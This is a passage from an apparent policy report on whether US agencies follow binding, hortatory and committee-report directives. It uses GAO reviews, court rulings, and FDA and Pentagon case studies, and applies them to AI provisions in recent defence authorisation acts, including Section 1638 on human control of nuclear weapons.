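Comparing offices that all received the same instruction can help explain why compliance varies, but it doesn't show whether the instruction changed what they did. GAO found that at least three of the 28 defence bodies facing workforce cuts under the administration's fiscal 2026 budget request, including the Joint Staff, did not give Congress the required explanation of why and how they would make the cuts (Defense One, 2026). That finding doesn't show whether the requirement made the other bodies plan their cuts more carefully.

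#### What happened when the instruction lapsed

Many directives expire, and an evaluator can then see whether the practice stops. If it stops soon afterward, it probably depended on the directive. A practice that continues is harder to interpret, because the agency may have formed a habit under the directive or may have wanted the practice all along.

Agencies kept asking committees for approval after *INS v. Chadha*, which suggests that legal force was not their main reason for asking. Section 1535 will provide another test when it expires at the end of 2027. If the steering committee still meets in 2028, that would suggest someone at the Pentagon finds it useful.

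#### Overlapping orders

When the president has ordered the same step as Congress, the evaluator can compare the two texts to see what only Congress included. If the agency carried out the shared provisions but skipped the ones found only in the statute, the president's order probably prompted it to act. A later president may also revoke the order while the statute stands, which lets the evaluator separate their effects.

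GAO's recommendations can overlap with directives in the same way. In November 2026, GAO counted more than 60 directives in the fiscal 2026 NDAA that matched its earlier work and recommendations. An agency that carries out one of these may have been acting on GAO's advice before Congress issued the directive. GAO requires its staff to document a cause-and-effect link between its work and a result before it counts the result as a benefit, but few people who claim that a directive worked do the same.

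### Provisions the president objected to

When presidents sign a bill, they sometimes issue a signing statement that objects to parts of it, usually on constitutional grounds. Agencies then know that the president opposes a provision, so their compliance with it ought to show whether presidential opposition weakens even binding law. In 2007 the chairmen of the Senate Appropriations Committee and the House Judiciary Committee asked GAO to find out what had happened to provisions that President George W. Bush had objected to.

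For *Presidential Signing Statements Accompanying the Fiscal Year 2006 Appropriations Acts* (June 2007), GAO's lawyers found 160 such provisions and examined 19. Agencies had carried out 10 as written and had not carried out six. The other three were "not triggered", meaning the conditions for action had not arisen. For *Presidential Signing Statements* (December 2007), the lawyers examined 10 more provisions, chosen by the chairmen. One applied to two agencies, so there were 11 instances, of which agencies had carried out six and had not carried out three. The other two were not triggered.

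Kepplinger's testimony in March 2008 combined the two reviews.

| Result | June 2007 | December 2007 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out as written | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Not carried out as written | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Not triggered | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total instances | 19 | 11 | 30 |

Without the five untriggered cases, agencies carried out 16 of 25, or 64%. Every one of these provisions was law.

The nine failures vary widely. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had not built a required registry of disaster contractors 14 months after the law passed. The Pentagon took 38 days to answer one of two inquiries covered by the 21-day rule. The Agriculture Department told appropriators before it moved money to its chief information officer but did not ask for the required approval. Border officials in the Tucson area were supposed to relocate their checkpoints every seven days. They said the checkpoints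 could not move, closed them for short periods instead, and called the provision "advisory", although it was in an enacted law. On the four grades, the border officials changed their practice, but not in the way Congress had written.

The tally also depends on how GAO classified cases. Congress told the Interior Secretary to appoint nine people to a commission on a natural area along the Rio Grande. Two years later the commission still had no members, but GAO did not count the case among the nine failures.

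GAO could not conclude that the signing statements had caused the failures because it lacked a counterfactual. It had not examined how often agencies carry out provisions that the president accepts. The agencies gave ordinary explanations for some failures. The emergency agency, for instance, said that it did not normally produce the kind of housing plan that Congress had asked for.

The sample is also a poor guide to military AI. When GAO chose the 19 provisions, it left out those whose execution would be hard to check because of secrecy and those the president had objected to solely as commander in chief. Only three of the 29 provisions in the two reviews involved the Pentagon, too few to estimate how often it carries out provisions as written. It had not done so for two of the three.

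### How often agencies do what GAO recommends

GAO's best-known compliance figure is the share of its own past recommendations that agencies have implemented. According to GAO's *Performance* page, that share was 78% in fiscal 2026, against a target of 80%. It was 76% in fiscal 2021, 77% in 2022, 75% in 2023, 70% in 2024 and 77% in 2025.

The figure covers a five-year window. For fiscal 2026, GAO calculated the share of its fiscal 2021 recommendations that agencies had implemented by the end of September 2026. Before fiscal 2025 the window was four years, and the extra year accounts for about four of the seven points in the rise from 70% to 77%. In GAO's historical data, agencies had typically implemented 70% of recommendations after four years and 74% after five.

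GAO's recommendations are effectively soft directives. GAO is part of the legislative branch and cannot order an agency to act, yet agencies carry out about three-quarters of what it recommends, compared with 64% of the legally binding provisions in the signing-statement reviews. The two rates aren't really comparable, because agencies had five years to act on the recommendations but often under two to carry out the provisions, and the president had objected to all of those provisions. Still, the figures are enough to show that agencies don't simply ignore requests that no one can enforce.

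The rate doesn't apply to an ordinary sentence in a committee report, though. GAO writes its recommendations to be specific, feasible and cost-effective, and addresses them to someone with the authority to act. Its staff update the status of each one at least once a year in a public database, and it sends agency heads letters about the most important ones. In the repeated-play model, that means the chance that somebody notices neglect is close to 100%. A committee that writes "the committee encourages the department to consider" and never follows up should expect a lower rate.

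GAO calls the measure conservative because it counts only full implementation. GAO's long-running work on duplicated federal programmes shows the effect. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that, as of March 2026, Congress and agencies had fully dealt with 1,538 of the 2,148 items addressed to them, or 72%. Including the 124 they had partly dealt with raises the figure to 77%.

In other respects the rate makes agencies look more responsive than they are, or at least is less informative than it seems. An implemented recommendation can fall into any of the four grades. GAO recorded a benefit when the Navy wrote plans for predictive maintenance, which uses sensors to decide when equipment needs work, and named an office to run it. It also recorded one for a changed outcome, when the Small Business Administration tightened its checks on pandemic loans and saved $16.6 billion by turning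 down ineligible or fraudulent applications. GAO verifies that the agency took the step, but an agency that had already planned the step counts the same as one that GAO persuaded.

Because of the five-year window, the 78% figure covers recommendations from fiscal 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The measure will not cover the 1,173 new recommendations GAO made in fiscal 2026 until fiscal 2031. GAO did report in November that agencies had acted on its recommendations about overseeing AI, but that comes from a separate count of the year's improvements, not a rate.

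The average also hides differences between subjects and agencies. GAO reported in January 2026 that agencies had implemented about 84% of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations made since 2010. The Energy Department's five-year rate was 73% when the government-wide rate was 77%, according to Legis1, and the department had completed only five of the 30 priority recommendations that GAO listed in April 2025. Priority recommendations are those that could, for example, save large sums or bring a programme back within the law. The department has had much less than five years to act on that list, but readers could not tell from a four-point gap in the overall rate that 24 of its most important items were still open.

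## Language that urges but does not require

GAO checks at least once a year whether agencies have acted on its recommendations, but nobody routinely checks whether they have acted on statutory language that urges them to do something without requiring it. Such hortatory language includes "sense of Congress" provisions, "should" clauses, and statements of policy, in which Congress declares what the policy of the United States is.

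No systematic study has measured how often agencies comply. The Congressional Research Service informally surveyed the subjects of recent "sense of" measures and found that many concerned foreign policy, but gave no figures on what agencies did afterwards. The available evidence comes from lawsuits, a study of foreign aid and the later history of individual clauses.

### Why a signed opinion is still an opinion

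One chamber can state its opinion in a simple resolution, and both can do so in a concurrent resolution. Neither goes to the president, so neither can bind an agency. Both are also cheap signals, as Section 2 uses the term, because the Senate normally takes them up by unanimous consent.

A "sense of" provision in a bill states an opinion of Congress. It has no force of law either, even though both chambers pass it and the president signs it with the rest of the bill.

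Judges have reached the same answer, most fully in *Yang v. California Department of Social Services*, a 1999 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Chong Yia Yang, a Hmong man from Laos, had fought for the United States in the Vietnam War and later became a permanent resident. In 1996 Congress barred most legal immigrants from food stamps, with an exception for veterans, but Hmong fighters did not meet the legal definition. In 1997 Congress added that it was the sense of Congress that they "should be considered veterans" for certain welfare benefits. The Agriculture Department acknowledged this view in a notice but concluded that it did not authorise any food stamps. California cut off Yang's benefits on 1 September 1997.

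Yang sued and lost. The judges called the provision "precatory", meaning that it urged but did not require. They cited the phrase "sense of the Congress", the word "should" and the heading "Congressional Statement". They also noted that Congress had directly amended the exception for veterans elsewhere in the same chapter, so it knew how to change who qualified. Two members who welcomed the provision had told the House that Congress needed to go further.

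The Ninth Circuit relied on a 1992 First Circuit ruling about a "bill of rights" for mental health patients, in which Congress had urged states to review their laws. The First Circuit decided that patients could not sue under the bill of rights because it neither required nor prohibited anything.

A statement of policy sounds firmer than an opinion, but a federal trial court also found one unenforceable in *Greenberg v. Bush* (2001). The plaintiffs accused the executive branch of violating a joint resolution in support of a Jewish homeland by encouraging a Palestinian state. Joint resolutions generally go to the president, but the judge held that this one declared a general policy and gave nobody rights that a court could enforce. A trial court's ruling carries less weight than an appeals court's, and the judge had other reasons for dismissing the case.

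Language that only urges can still support a litigant's reading of a mandatory clause. Yang's lawyers cited cases in which judges seemed to enforce "sense of" provisions, but the Ninth Circuit explained that those judges had used the provisions only to support their reading of other, mandatory clauses. Someone suing over an agency's AI system could use such language the same way, but would still need a mandatory clause.

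### Should, shall and may

When Congress uses several of these words in one sentence, the word that governs the whole sentence matters most. In the telecommunications law, for instance, Congress provided that the Federal Communications Commission "shall" base its universal phone service policies on a list of principles, each worded only as a "should". One principle is that people in rural areas should have access to services at rates reasonably comparable to those in cities.

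An agency can lose a lawsuit over "should" language when a "shall" governs it. In *Qwest v. FCC*, the Tenth Circuit (2001) treated "should" as a recommendation, without the obligation of "shall". But because a "shall" governed the statute's "should" principles, the commission could only balance them against one another when they conflicted, not abandon them to pursue some other goal. The court sent the commission's funding order back, partly because the commission had not properly defined "reasonably comparable".

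Judges do not always agree on whether "should" is mandatory. The Fifth Circuit read another clause in the same law, that federal support "should be explicit and sufficient", as a direct command. The Tenth Circuit later found the criticism of that reading cogent but did not have to decide the question.

"May" gives permission. Under the food stamp law, a state agency "may" issue benefits to certain immigrants whom the 1996 law excluded. Yang argued that California should have used this power, but the Ninth Circuit refused to consider the argument because he had not raised it in the lower court.

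The table compares these clauses with the two AI provisions discussed below, on which no court appears to have ruled.

| Subject | What Congress enacted | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Food stamps for Hmong veterans, 1997 | They "should be considered veterans" | Nobody gained a right to benefits |
| Food stamps for Hmong veterans, 1998 | The bar on benefits "shall not apply" to them | They qualified again from 1 November 1998 |
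| Food stamps for certain excluded immigrants | A state agency "may" issue them | States could choose |
| Rural phone service | The commission "shall" follow principles about what "should" happen | It could balance the principles but not abandon them |
| AI in Pentagon audits, fiscal 2026 | Secretaries "shall encourage" its use | They must encourage it, but nobody has to use it |
| AI and nuclear weapons, fiscal 2025 | AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards | No official has a duty that a court would be likely to enforce |

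### What happened after Congress urged

The Agriculture Department cited Congress's wish about Hmong veterans in writing but still ended the benefits. It had little choice, because the 1996 bar was binding and Congress's opinion could not repeal it. Language that urges but does not require can influence only decisions that the law already leaves to the agency.

Congress then passed the binding exception in June 1998, less than a year after the department's notice. The Ninth Circuit concluded that Congress had meant the earlier provision "to plant a seed for future legislation". This is about as good an outcome as a "sense of Congress" provision can have, but the new law was not retroactive, and Yang lost 14 months of food stamps.

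Foreign aid provides the best figures. The appropriators set minimum sums for particular purposes each year, and provide either that the money "shall be made available" or that it "should be". CSIS's *Earmarks and Directives in the Foreign Operations Appropriation* (2021), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls these hard and soft directives. (Its soft category also includes amounts that appear only in committee reports.)

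For fiscal 2016 and 2017 the appropriators funded a food security programme at just over $1 billion a year and used "should". The Trump administration then asked for cuts of about 50% in three successive budgets. Congress kept the full amount each time and switched to "shall", starting in a year when Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House. The appropriators evidently accepted "should" only while the administration wanted to spend the money, which fits the theory that cheap talk works best between parties who want the same thing.

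In fiscal 1999, all 14 sector directives in the foreign aid budget were soft. By fiscal 2020 there were 55, of which 23 were hard. CSIS attributes the growth in directives partly to declining trust between Congress and successive administrations. But the largest sector directive in 2020, $5.93 billion for HIV/AIDS, was still soft. Presidents Bush and Obama had mostly agreed with Congress on that funding.

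CSIS could compare the president's request with what agencies allocated only for fiscal 2016. Sectors that traditionally had hard directives got $869 million more than the request. Agriculture, with a soft directive, and democracy programmes, with a hard one, together got $801 million less. The president had asked for far more for democracy than the directive required, so agencies could cut that funding without breaking the directive. The figures suggest that "shall" protects a minimum and that agencies can easily move money above it, but the figures don't show how often an agency ignored a "should".

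### AI in the Pentagon's audits

According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the fiscal 2026 NDAA contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, many meant to speed up adoption. In one of these, Section 1007, Congress orders the Secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force to encourage the use of AI in audits of the Defense Department's financial statements, "to the greatest extent practicable" (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1007*).

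The clause is technically a statutory mandate because it uses the verb "shall encourage", but a secretary could probably comply with a one-page memo. Congress did not specify whom the secretaries should encourage. The section sets no deadline, provides no money, and does not require a report or a check on whether the AI gets the accounts right. The heading refers to fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, but the clause has no end date.

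The second half of the section is firmer. The director of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office "shall oversee" the adoption of AI in financial management and business operations, in coordination with the research under secretary and the inspector general. A committee therefore at least knows which official to contact.

Section 1007 added little to existing policy beyond that assignment. The Pentagon was already pushing AI across its work, and the secretaries will probably comply because they already wanted what they were asked to encourage. If the Pentagon's finance offices use more AI in 2027, an evaluator will have no good way to tell whether Congress caused the increase.

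### AI and nuclear command

The best-known nonbinding provision on AI is section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA. The first of its two parts, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is a sense of Congress that AI could strengthen early warning networks, make military planning more efficient and improve models of how weapons work. Congress adds that "particular care must be taken" not to put the country's most critical strategic assets at greater risk, but this does not legally require anything because it is part of a statement of opinion.

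The second part states a US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress names three things to protect: the functioning of weapons, checks that orders come from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

Congress did not prohibit any use of AI, make any official responsible or define "compromise". The last of the protected items covers the people who carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the analysis behind that decision. An AI system could sort the warning data and rank the options without violating that principle, and the first part of the section supports the use of AI in early warning and planning.

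The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions. Section 1638 is narrower on that point. President Biden and China's leader Xi Jinping had also agreed on human control in Lima in November 2024, weeks before the bill became law, as Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) pointed out. Section 1638 mainly put the commitment into law, which a new administration cannot rewrite as it can a posture review.

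Several descriptions make the provision on human control of nuclear weapons sound much stronger than it is. The advocacy group Encode helped develop the provision, and its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* presents it as "ensuring" that the final authorisation stays under human control. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* says Congress directed that nuclear weapons "must" remain under meaningful human control. AGORA's summary uses "requires", directly above the provision's text, which uses "should". Congress did give orders in other sections of the act, including one, listed by ETO, to set up a forum on AI within the combatant commands.

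There is no public sign that section 1638 changed a nuclear system, though much of the evidence would be secret. The use of AI has continued. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, called AI and machine learning "integral" to its mission of interpreting large streams of data. He credited the Pentagon's drive for an "AI-first" workforce, in a passage that Daryl Kimball quotes in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). None of this breaches section 1638, which leaves room for such uses of AI.

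### Reasons to accept a "should"

A member who cannot get a "shall" may still want the weaker word in the law, because members can cite an enacted principle later. In September 2026 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey urged President Trump to get China to commit to human control of nuclear launches. According to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026), they told him, in words close to section 1638, that the principle already governed US policy. The Congressional Research Service finds that foreign governments watch "sense of" measures closely for shifts in US priorities, so a clause with little effect inside the Pentagon might still matter in a negotiation.

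Language that urges but does not require can also protect an official who already wants to do what Congress urges. Suppose an engineer wants a person to confirm every message that passes through an AI filter, and a contractor objects to the delay. The engineer can cite section 1638 and argue that she is following national policy. In the model from Section 2, this makes complying easier. In 1934 the US attorney general read a "sense of Congress" resolution about shipping farm products similarly, as a guide that did not bind officials. But this argument concerns only what such language allows. Evidence that an official has used it to win a dispute over an AI system would be far more persuasive, and none has surfaced.

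The Hmong veterans and food security funding cases better support the claim that urging helps bring about a later mandate. But those cases are known because a lawsuit or a budget fight followed, and forgotten clauses are much harder to find. The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because the idea behind the proposed mandate predates section 1638. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text that would ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces that idea to a bipartisan effort in 2023.

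A weak clause may make a strong one harder to pass if members of Congress come to believe the problem is solved. Markey and Lieu, who were among those who sought the 2023 ban, have told the president that human control is already US policy, so they now have to explain to colleagues why Congress still needs to require it.

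## Instructions in committee reports

Agencies seem to take instructions in committee reports more seriously than "should" clauses, even though Congress enacts the clauses and not the reports. The Commerce Department tells its staff to comply with report instructions as a matter of policy, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has followed most of those it has received.

### How staff write the instructions

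An appropriations subcommittee drafts its report alongside the bill, and the full committee can amend the draft when it meets to approve the bill. Members who dislike an instruction can later try to block its funding. In an example Aherne gives from the fiscal 2022 bills, House appropriators' report set aside $20 million for an Energy Department office that works on economic impact and diversity, and a floor amendment proposed to bar the office from receiving anything under the act. If the amendment had become law, the office could not have received the $20 million.

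Appropriators also get expert help with the wording of their reports. Gluck and Bressman (2013) surveyed 137 congressional staff members from both parties and both chambers, including lawyers in the Offices of Legislative Counsel, who turn members' ideas into bill text. Almost all of those lawyers said they never write committee reports, except for those assigned to appropriations, who do. So when an appropriations report replaces last year's "directs" with "encourages", an agency can reasonably assume that someone chose the weaker word on purpose.

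Much of a report consists of numbers. For fiscal 2023, the House committee's bill gave one health account, for birth defects and disabilities, a single sum of $225,060,000, and the report divided that sum by purpose. An official who read only the bill would not have known how the committee wanted the money spent.

### How one department logs and answers them

The Commerce Department's *Budget, Performance and Program Analysis Handbook*, in a volume from December 2008, sets out what happens next. (Commerce houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose AI testing appropriators fund partly through report language.)

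The department's budget office lists every instruction by bureau, with its deadline. The bureaus check the list against the reports and draft replies. Normally the department acts only on instructions that appear in both the House and Senate reports, or that the negotiators adopt in the final report, but the budget office can make exceptions for sensitive ones. Each reply must quote the instruction exactly, describe what the bureau is doing about it, give a date and mention any obstacles. If two committees ask about the same subject in different words, the bureau writes two replies. A bureau that does not want to comply must explain why and say what it plans to do.

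The budget office then comments on the replies, the bureaus revise them, and the budget office sends them to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The department forwards them to the appropriators only after OMB approves. The president's budget staff have therefore read Commerce's answers, and could have changed them, before a committee receives them.

The department's policy is to do what the committees direct, "with few exceptions", unless that would break the law or "contradict Administration policy". The manual gives two reasons. When agencies have ignored report language, Congress has sometimes put the same instruction, or a stricter one, into the next year's act. The department also depends on the appropriators for its money. These reasons are close to the two explanations in Section 2, that officials read soft directives as a forecast of future law and that they have to face the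 same committee every year. The manual is good evidence that officials think this way but weaker evidence of what they do, because a policy of complying doesn't show that the department complied.

The exception for administration policy could also be very large, since a president can widen it at any time by changing the policy. For example, a committee might direct a bureau to have outsiders test an AI system before release, and the president might then order agencies to release such systems faster. Under the manual, the bureau could legally decline the committee's instruction and explain why in a paragraph that OMB has approved.

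### Four agencies, four procedures

Commerce's procedure is one of several. GAO's *Congressional Directives* (2008) compared procedures at the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Transportation Department's highway and transit agencies, and the Army Corps of Engineers' civil works programme. The study covered instructions about money, in statutes as well as reports. GAO found that the four did not agree on which instructions to count.

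| Agency | What it counted as a directive | How it handled one | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Money that the final appropriations bill added to the president's request | The comptroller sent each service or defence agency its list | Programme offices tracked the spending and did not have to report it upward |
| Energy | A named recipient, place and sum that the president had not requested, in the act or a report | Staff used the ordinary grant paperwork, without a competition | Programme offices, which looked up a project's status if appropriators asked |
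| Transportation | Highways: a named recipient, purpose and sum. Transit: any project named in law or a conference report | Both carried out nonbinding directives "to the extent possible" if the project was eligible | Staff followed projects in electronic systems and answered Congress's questions |
| Army Corps | Any change to a project's funding in the president's budget, or any text restricting how to spend it | Staff sorted directives by whether they fitted administration policy | Managers, in the same way as for every other project |

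The Corps had the most careful procedure for directives it did not like. Its regional divisions compared the reports and the act with the president's budget and found that most of the differences raised no difficulty, for example because Congress had given more money to a project the president already wanted. About 10% to 20% needed discussion, and for each of these a division wrote a fact sheet that cited the page of the report, named the interested members of Congress and rated the directive as consistent with executive branch policy, questionable or inconsistent. Headquarters and the office of the Army's assistant secretary then decided what to do. In a few cases the Corps did not carry out the project, and it told the members and committees concerned.

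More often, when a directive conflicted with policy, the Corps spent the money but did not ask for more in later budgets. The committee then got a year of work on a project that might never be finished.

The Pentagon, whose system matters most for AI, tracked directives the most loosely. Its accountants could follow the money. The Army wrote a note and a code into the funding document, and the Air Force's research laboratory gave each directive its own account code. But officials from all six Pentagon bodies that GAO interviewed said that once the money reached the programme offices, they did not check whether anyone had carried out the directive. The department had no central record of how the spending went and no routine for reporting it to Congress. The other three agencies did not regularly report to Congress on their directives either, although the transit agency sent a yearly list of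 projects whose money was about to lapse.

The Pentagon's definition also excluded instructions that came without added money, so the comptroller's list would have omitted a defence report's unfunded instruction that the Army test a model differently. It excluded everything from the Armed Services Committees as well, because authorisation bills do not provide funds.

GAO described the four agencies' procedures as officials explained them, but did not measure how often the agencies complied. It warned that the definitions were too inconsistent to compare the agencies' numbers. Transit officials said that 85% to 90% of the directives in their main construction programme were for projects they had already recommended in their own budget. Even perfect compliance with those directives would show almost nothing about Congress's influence. In research, by contrast, the transit agency said that most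 directives had not been requested and displaced work it considered more important. Research directives are therefore a better test of whether report language changes what an agency does.

### What the Food and Drug Administration did

Dolbow (2018), in *Agency Adherence To Legislative History*, studied compliance more directly by comparing appropriators' instructions to the FDA with what the agency then did. In fiscal 2017 the House and Senate reports contained 104 provisions aimed at the FDA, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Laura Dolbow Wins ABA Section of Administrative Law’s Gellhorn-Sargentich Essay Competition*, which describes an earlier, prize-winning paper on the same subject.

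Many of these instructions concerned guidance documents, in which the FDA tells companies how it interprets the law and what evidence it expects. Guidance doesn't bind companies, but they tend to follow it, and an agency can issue it with fewer formal steps than a regulation requires. The FDA issued most of the new guidance that appropriators asked for. Dolbow concludes that agencies follow report instructions "with high fidelity" while keeping flexibility in how they respond. Aherne, citing the study, says that the FDA complied with most of the instructions.

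Neither phrase is a rate. "The majority" could mean 55% or 95%, so it can't be meaningfully compared with GAO's 78% for its own recommendations. Any rate would also depend heavily on how the coder divides up the text. In the fiscal 2023 paragraph on blood donors from Section 1, the committee asked for three things but used "directs" for only one, a report to Congress. If the agency had only sent the report, it would have met one request out of three, or one out of one if the coder counted only what the committee "directs". The FDA relaxed its advice on blood donors in May 2023, but it had been funding the study behind that change since before the committee wrote the paragraph, so even meeting all three requests would not have shown that the committee caused the change.

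The FDA kept some discretion, partly because it sometimes used its expertise to resist an instruction. A committee can tell the agency to publish guidance on a subject, but the agency's scientists still have to decide what the evidence supports. Dolbow thinks this discretion protects against giving too much power to a committee, where a few members and their staff steer policy without a vote of Congress. She also worries that interest groups can capture a committee, and argues that its exchanges with the agency should be public.

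These findings may not hold at other agencies. In 2023 Aherne knew of no systematic review of compliance across agencies, only this study and older books that report strong anecdotal evidence from the 1960s. The FDA is probably a favourable case because it writes guidance anyway and publishes the result, so a committee, or a company that lobbied for the instruction, can easily see whether it has complied. In the terms of Section 2's model, complying takes the FDA little effort, and others are likely to notice if it doesn't comply. For a Pentagon office that has to rerun tests on a classified system, complying takes more effort and others are less likely to notice a failure.

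A second health agency's history shows how much pressure appropriators can apply. *Are Appropriators Actually Authorizers in Sheep's Clothing?* (Ginieczki 2010) follows the body now called the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality from 1989 to 2009. In 1995 a House appropriations subcommittee threatened to eliminate its funding. The next year, at the subcommittee's urging, the agency dropped its programme of guidelines for doctors, which had been one of the main reasons for creating it. Afterwards it answered appropriators' requests quickly and in detail, and its budget grew strongly, but it lost some control over its own direction. This is an insider's account, since Ginieczki was the agency's director of congressional affairs. It also concerns a small agency whose existence was in doubt, and Congress would not make such a threat against the Air Force over a test plan.

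### Why courts won't enforce them

The legal rule comes from a dispute about a fighter aircraft. In 1974 the negotiators on a defence spending bill wrote in their report that the Navy should adapt the Air Force's new fighter for aircraft carriers. The Navy instead chose a different design, which became the F/A-18. LTV Aerospace, which had offered a carrier version of the Air Force's plane, protested to GAO. GAO denied the protest in 1975 because the condition was in the report and not in the act.

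As GAO later summarised the ruling, an agency that ignores clear report language risks bad relations with its committees, and it has a practical but not a legal obligation to comply. Congress may prefer this arrangement because an agency with one large sum can move money when circumstances change, and Congress relies on the agency to "keep faith" with what the reports said. GAO reasoned the same way in 1976 in another dispute over Navy money.

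The Supreme Court adopted this view in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had run a programme in the Southwest that diagnosed and treated disabled Native American children. Congress had never mentioned the programme in a statute. The Service paid for it out of a lump sum and described it to appropriators, who mentioned it in their reports. In 1985 the Service ended the clinics to move their staff to a nationwide effort. Families sued and lost unanimously. The Court held that an agency may decide how to divide a lump sum, and that judges can't review the choice so long as it stays within the law. Statements in committee reports about the money don't legally bind the agency. The Court added that an agency that ignores Congress's expectations may face "grave political consequences", which leaves enforcement to the committees.

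### The order to disregard earmarks

Presidents have sometimes tried to change agencies' practical obligation to follow directives in committee reports. By the mid-2000s, many of these directives were earmarks for local projects. OMB counted 13,492 earmarks in fiscal 2005, worth about $18.9 billion. On 29 January 2008, President George W. Bush signed Executive Order 13457, which told agencies not to commit or spend money on the basis of earmarks found only in committee reports, other congressional documents or messages from members.

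The order still let agencies fund a project if the law required it or if they had decided for themselves that it had merit. It applied only to laws enacted after its date, so it did not affect the spending act that Bush had signed the month before.

The order also covered less than its reputation suggests. It defined an earmark as a direction that bypassed competition, named a location or recipient, or otherwise restricted the executive's control over how to allocate funds. An instruction to write a report, brief the committee's staff or reconsider a policy was usually not an earmark, so the order gave agencies no new reason to refuse it. Most of the instructions that matter for AI safety are of this sort. But appropriators who wanted to put $5 million into a particular laboratory's AI testing now had to get the instruction into law to be sure the agency would follow it.

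### How a statute makes a report binding

On 30 January 2008, the day after Bush signed the order, Senators Robert Byrd and Thad Cochran, the two senior members of the Senate Appropriations Committee, asked GAO whether seven provisions of the 2008 spending act had done that. GAO's lawyers answered on 25 February in *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2008* (2008), opinion B-316010.

The act combined 11 regular spending bills. Congress had not held a conference, so the House Appropriations chairman printed an explanatory statement in the Congressional Record. In section 4 of the act, Congress said agencies should treat the statement as if it came from a conference committee. As Section 1 explained, that alone doesn't make the statement binding. But Congress went further in the seven provisions. For instance, it gave the Institute of Museum and Library Services $268,193,000, "of which $18,610,000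 shall be available" for projects "in the amounts specified in the explanatory statement".

GAO started from the ordinary rule that legislative history is informative but not binding, citing *Lincoln v. Vigil* and its own rulings of 1975 and 1976. It then found that courts had allowed Congress to turn outside documents into law by referring to them for more than a century. In 1958 the Supreme Court upheld a federal criminal law that adopted the criminal laws of the states. In 1992 it accepted a timber law that defined protected areas by reference to an environmental impact statement, which is not a law. In 2001 a federal trial court, in a case brought by Hershey Foods, upheld an act that enacted an entire bill by citing its number and date.

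GAO drew two conditions from these cases. Congress must clearly intend to adopt the outside text, and readers must be able to tell exactly what it has adopted. The seven provisions met the first condition because Congress had used "shall" and phrases such as "in the amounts specified". They met the second because section 4 identified the statement by its author, date and place in the Record, so it could refer to only one document. The projects in the statement's table under the institute's heading added up to exactly $18,610,000.

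Three provisions required a calculation because Congress had given certain grants 98% of the amounts listed in the statement. In one of them, the act set the total at $179,830,000, which implies a listed total of $183.5 million. A project with a grant listed at $500,000 was legally entitled to $490,000 from the agency. GAO reasoned that anyone who did the calculation would get the same answer.

The president never signed the explanatory statement, which raised a constitutional objection. GAO relied on the Hershey case to answer it. Both chambers had passed the act, including its reference to the statement, and the president had signed the act. He could have read the adopted text in the Congressional Record before signing.

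GAO concluded that the agencies had to spend the money according to the tables. It did not ask the agencies for their views, because the committee wanted a quick answer. The opinion covers only the allocations, and in some cases the terms and conditions, that the seven provisions adopt. Everything else in the same statement, including any advice on how to run a programme, remained nonbinding, even where it appears on the same page as a binding allocation.

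The two conditions suggest that, in an AI provision, references work well for tables and badly for prose. "The amounts specified in the table" is unambiguous. If Congress adopted by reference a paragraph telling an agency to use "appropriate testing", the agency would have a legal duty, but it would be unclear what the duty required.

### Years without reports

When Congress can't agree on regular spending bills, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly extends the previous year's funding. Aherne notes that these usually come without report language, even when they last the whole year. Because agencies keep their funding but lose the instructions, these periods are about the closest thing available to an experiment on whether the instructions affect what agencies do.

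Most of the government had no committee reports to follow in fiscal 2007, and the Energy Department's response is well documented. The department told anyone who had received money through a past directive to apply for a formal merit review if they wanted more. Its Office of Science received few applications, and the department funded far fewer such projects than in earlier years. The old directives had evidently been supporting work that the department would not have chosen, or that its recipients did not expect to survive a review. But the change can't be attributed to the absence of reports alone, because the stopgap law also ordered agencies to disregard the previous year's directives.

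Congress repeated the arrangement in March 2025 for the rest of fiscal 2025, this time including the Pentagon. The Appropriations Committees had written reports on their own defence bills the previous summer, but no final statement reconciled them. The law set amounts for the Pentagon's accounts but, much as in *Lincoln v. Vigil*, gave few legal instructions about how to divide the large sum in each one.

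Under the procedure that GAO described in 2008, the Pentagon comptroller's list starts from the additions that appropriators make in the final bill. If there are none, the services have nothing to tag, and a programme manager has no coded sum that someone may ask about. An official who still wanted to follow the appropriators' wishes could read the two committees' draft reports and carry out whatever they agreed on, much as Commerce's rule about requests in both reports suggests. Aherne allows that such reports may give some indication of what Congress wants, but the stopgap's amounts may not match them, and they are little help where they conflict.

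The stopgap did not affect the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which had become law in December 2024 with its own explanatory statement. That gives an evaluator a comparison. Take AI projects that only the appropriators had asked for, and AI projects that the Armed Services Committees had asked for, and see which ones Pentagon offices dropped in 2025. A new administration with new priorities took office that January, but it would have affected both groups. If offices dropped mainly the appropriators' projects, the missing reports are the likelier cause. (Money is a complication here, since the Armed Services Committees can't provide any.)

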